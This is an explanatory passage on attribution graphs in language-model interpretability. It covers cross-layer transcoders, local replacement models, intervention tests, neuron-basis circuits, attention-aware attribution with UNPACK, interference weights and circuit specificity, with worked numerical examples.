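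Cross-layer transcoders shorten explanations. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and with one transcoder per layer, each repetition needs its own feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain made up only of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder represented them all with features in layer 1. But the original model may have performed those steps. Ameisen and colleagues observed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph doesn't show.

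Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million features had an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

### From a substitute to an exact copy

One can test the transcoder by running the model with it in place of the MLPs. In the 18-layer model, this substitution left the most likely next token unchanged on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a transcoder that changes half of these predictions is a poor basis for explaining any of them.

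Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate copy for each prompt, called the local replacement model. It takes its attention weights and normalisation scales from the original model's run on that prompt. At every layer and position, it also adds the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's reconstruction. If an MLP outputs (1, 0.2) and the features reconstruct (0.9, 0.3), the copy adds the constant (0.1, −0.1).

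Every activation and logit then matches the original. As with Golden's detached Jacobian, the match follows from the construction, so it isn't evidence that the copy works the same way as the model. The two can still respond differently when something changes.

### Building the graph

The attribution graph describes this local copy. Building one takes five steps:

1. Run the prompt and record the active features, the reconstruction errors, the attention weights and the normalisation scales.
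2. Create a node for each active feature at each position, each token embedding, each reconstruction error and each output logit of interest.
3. For each feature or logit, run a backward pass from its input vector. Stop the gradient at MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation scales.
4. Multiply each earlier node's output by the resulting slope. The product is the weight of the edge between the two nodes.
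5. Remove nodes and edges with little influence on the logits.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the graph does not explain what produces them. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the same kinds of edges for any model with trained transcoders.

Take a residual stream with two numbers per position. A feature s has an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of (1, 0.5), so it adds (2, 1) to the stream. A later feature t at the same position has the encoder vector (0.6, −0.4) and reads the stream after normalisation with a frozen scale of 2. The decoder and encoder have a dot product of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the edge from s to t is

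2 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.4

The signal from s to t travels along the residual connections around every block between the two features. It passes through no non-linearity, because the non-linearity for s is applied before the decoder and the one for t is applied after the encoder. If an MLP in between also responds to s, separate edges represent that response, one from s to a feature of that MLP and one from that feature to t. The edge from s to t is thus a direct contribution in the earlier sense, except that it adds to a feature's input instead of to a logit.

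If s writes to several layers before t reads, the edge weight uses the sum of s's decoder vectors for those layers. Suppose s also writes (0, 1) per unit of activation to the next layer. The sum is then (1, 1.5), and its dot product with t's encoder vector is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the edge weight is zero.

Features at different positions are connected only through attention heads. A head multiplies the signal by a frozen attention weight and a fixed matrix, so this step is also linear. An edge is the sum of the contributions from all routes made of residual connections and heads. The contributions can be summed because every step is linear, which isn't true of paths through the full network, as the two-block example showed.

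The edges into a feature sum to its pre-activation, which is the input to its JumpReLU. Suppose feature t receives 0.4 from s, 0.9 from a token embedding and −0.2 from an error node, for a total of 1.1. If its threshold is 0.8, its activation is 1.1. Without s, the total would be 0.7 and t would switch off, so its activation would fall by 1.1 even though the edge from s is only 0.4. The graph splits each feature's input exactly, but it doesn't predict how the activation changes when that input crosses the threshold.

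### Influence over several steps

Edges cover single steps, so finding the important nodes requires combining them. Ameisen and colleagues replace the edge weights with their absolute values and rescale the inputs of each node to sum to 1. With A for the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning by this measure typically removes 90% of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by only 20%. But taking absolute values discards additivity, so two routes that cancel in the model both count as influence. Ding and colleagues instead follow only positive edges, which leaves out inhibition. Each edge is exact, but the scores used to select which edges an analyst sees are heuristics.

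### What the graph leaves out

The first drawback is reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues measure it with a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes. On one sample prompt, the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with single-layer ones. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs are mostly features, was 0.80 and 0.78, respectively. The error can be much larger on unusual text. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

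The graph also takes the attention weights as given. On a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", it correctly traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that a head attended there because "Aunt" came just before. Ameisen and colleagues describe the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. They call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

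Inactive features have no nodes, even when their inactivity matters. In Haiku, features for "can't answer" tend to be active unless features for a familiar name suppress them. Say such a feature gets +1 by default and −1.5 from the name, so its pre-activation is −0.5 and its activation is zero. The suppression explains why the model answers, but the graph omits the −1.5 edge because the suppressed feature has no node. An analyst who suspects this can add the feature by hand. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues paired prompts about known people, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about unknown ones, such as an invented "Michael Batkin". They then focused on features that were active on at least one prompt in every pair. They have no general way to find the relevant features among tens of millions of inactive ones.

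### Intervention tests

Because the replacement model may work differently from the original, Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing features in the original. On "36+59=", Haiku's graph had separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit route and left the other mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, though by the same logic it should have been 92. The researchers advise against reading much into the exact digits.

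A broader test on the 18-layer model, using 20 prompts, removed each feature in the graphs in turn and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph averaged 0.72. A feature's influence over all paths also predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edge to the logit did.

The 0.72 is encouraging, but the test was lenient. The researchers froze the attention weights in the original model as well, so the experiment could not detect errors caused by freezing them. They also note that the interventions confirm direct edges almost automatically, so only effects that pass through other features are really being tested. In their case studies, setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the answer, and they had to use negative multiples of the features' values instead. They suspect that the features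 capture only part of each mechanism.

A stricter test made the same change in the local copy and the original model and compared the results. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over later layers, so an edge between features in nearby layers is more reliable than a long chain of edges. The sizes of the effects also became much less accurate than their directions. Larger transcoders reproduced the directions slightly less accurately, despite their smaller reconstruction errors.

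### Tracing through the model's own units

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues questioned whether the substitute was necessary in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. A model's own MLP units reproduce the block's output exactly, so a graph built from them needs no error nodes and no additional training. The usual objection to using these units is that too many of them take part in any one behaviour.

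They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" rather than "is". They scored units on 300 pairs of training prompts and kept the top-scoring ones as the circuit. On held-out prompts, they replaced the values of all other units with their averages. A circuit passes if the gap between the model's scores for the two verbs remains after this replacement but disappears when the circuit's own units are replaced instead.

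Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after its second weight matrix. Using the MLP's hidden units instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Sparse autoencoder features still had an advantage when the scores were computed with integrated gradients, but this advantage disappeared with RelP, where about 200 units gave almost perfect results.

They also scored connections among the top 1,000 units. Stopping the gradient at intermediate MLPs, as Ameisen and colleagues do, worked best, probably because without the stops an edge's score also includes effects through units that have their own edges. This version preserved over 80% of the behaviour with about 100,000 edges, which is still far too many for a person to read.

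The method selected 257 units for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers then picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". These matched groups that Anthropic's researchers had found with transcoders in a different model. Scaling the activations of a group's units changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Changing a single unit could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 similar questions tested. This is good evidence that some units have a clear role, but it covers less than a tenth of the circuit because the researchers selected the units by hand.

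RelP keeps the original units, so it relies on a convention for gated units, and other exact splits would credit earlier units differently. The experiments suggest that the convention works, but RelP's linearity comes from its rule for the backward pass, whereas attribution between transcoder features requires no choice of rule. RelP also freezes the attention weights, so the "Aunt Sally" problem remains.

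Others have since returned to units for practical reasons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected units steered open models about as well as trained methods did. The units usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword search.

### One graph that includes attention

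Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (May 2026), extend the graph to the attention weights. They treat heads and MLPs as the same operation, φ(S)U. The scores S determine how strongly to select each entry, and U holds what each entry contributes. For a head the entries are source positions, and for an MLP they are units. Their algorithm, UNPACK, holds the selections φ(S) at their observed values and passes credit back from a logit in two stages:

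1. Divide a component's credit among its entries in proportion to what each added to the output.
2. Divide each entry's credit among the earlier components that built it. In a head, a third goes to the components behind the value, a third to those behind the key and a third to those behind the query.

The second stage works because a query-key score is a sum over earlier components when either the query or the key is held fixed. Suppose a source position has a credit of 0.6, which is split equally among three branches, so each gets 0.2. If two components contributed 2.5 and 0.5 to the key side of the score, they share the key branch's 0.2 in that proportion and receive 0.167 and 0.033. A component that helped the head find "Sally" can therefore get credit, which it can't in the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues.

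UNPACK's shares do not always sum to 1. To limit the shares when contributions partly cancel, UNPACK keeps the denominator at no less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions. With contributions of 2 and −1, the denominator is 2.4 instead of 1. The shares are then 0.83 and −0.42, so only 42% of the credit is passed on. The rule also does not account for the softmax's response. A component that raises every position's score equally has no effect on the attention weights, but it still receives credit through the key branch.

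Chen and colleagues score the connections between components using the spread of a component's contributions over positions, which avoids the softmax problem. They tested these connections on Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters by cutting single components off from all later heads or all later MLPs and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. Within layers, the rank correlation between this drop in performance and the connection scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

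They tested the credit assignments on the name task in GPT-2 Small, where earlier researchers had used interventions to establish which heads feed which. Starting from the later head of a known connection, UNPACK found heads with the expected role in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better. It also identified the correct input branch, ranking the heads that suppress the repeated name first among the query inputs of the heads that copy the answer, but tenth among their key inputs.

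That ranking left out the first layer, whose components receive high credit on any prompt. In control prompts without a repeated name, the known components in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often among the credited inputs, while first-layer components barely changed. Chen and colleagues compare the first-layer components to a bias term. The insensitivity to equal shifts in the scores may partly explain this behavior. Chen and colleagues needed a matched set of control prompts to separate these constant contributions from the task's mechanism, and they note that no such set exists for some tasks.

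### Interference weights

The part of an edge that runs along residual connections is the source's activation times a virtual weight (here the dot product of decoder and encoder), divided by the normalisation scale. Virtual weights are the same for every prompt, so in principle they could reveal a model's general rules. This is hard in practice because models represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be orthogonal. For example, three unit vectors spread evenly over a plane have dot products of −0.5 with each other, so a feature that reads one of them also receives input from the other two, whether or not that is useful.

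Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, define interference weights as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation, fitted a transcoder to its MLP, and wrote out all of the about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. For samples of these weights, they measured how removing each one changed the loss.

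The model's largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. On the unfinished word "ACETYLCHOLIN", this weight raises the logit of a wrong continuation, but other paths outweigh it. A graph for that prompt could show the edge with the exact amount the model added to the logit, even though the edge doesn't reflect anything useful the model learned.

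Turner and colleagues estimated how much each weight shifts the output probabilities to find the weights that matter. Removing the 70% with the smallest effects raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. This worked far better than removing the weights that were smallest in magnitude. The weights with the largest effects were nearly always helpful.

The remainder is still too large to read. Of 7,765 sampled weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take an estimated 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues conclude that deleting interference weights isn't enough to produce a readable description, which needs a better set of features. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update*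 that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its main focus from fully understanding models' mechanisms to research likely to help safety work within about 18 months.

### Consistency and specificity

A graph explains one prompt, but researchers usually want to know how a model performs a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits support generalizing from single prompts to a task. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores from EAP-IG or RelP. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the examples.

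They measured two properties. Reuse is the share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task after deleting its own circuit, minus the average drop after deleting another task's circuit.

| Circuit made of | Scores from | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
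| MLP units | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP units | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs recur across examples, but largely because every task needs the same components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLPs. Circuits of units are specific to their task, except on the name task, where deleting the circuit left accuracy unchanged. But they include only a small fraction of the units that score highly on any one example.

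This is compatible with the 200-unit result of Arora and colleagues. They averaged scores over sentences built from one template at a time, which favours units that recur, and tested whether the selected units were enough to preserve the behaviour. Li and Subramani instead measured what share of each example's list of units recurs.

The scoring method also mattered, and at the component level it affected the circuit more than the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

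Learned features don't obviously solve the problem. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as circuits of units and only slightly more consistent. Ameisen and colleagues had the same difficulty with transcoders. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. To deal with this, they group related features by hand, which they acknowledge is laborious and probably loses information.
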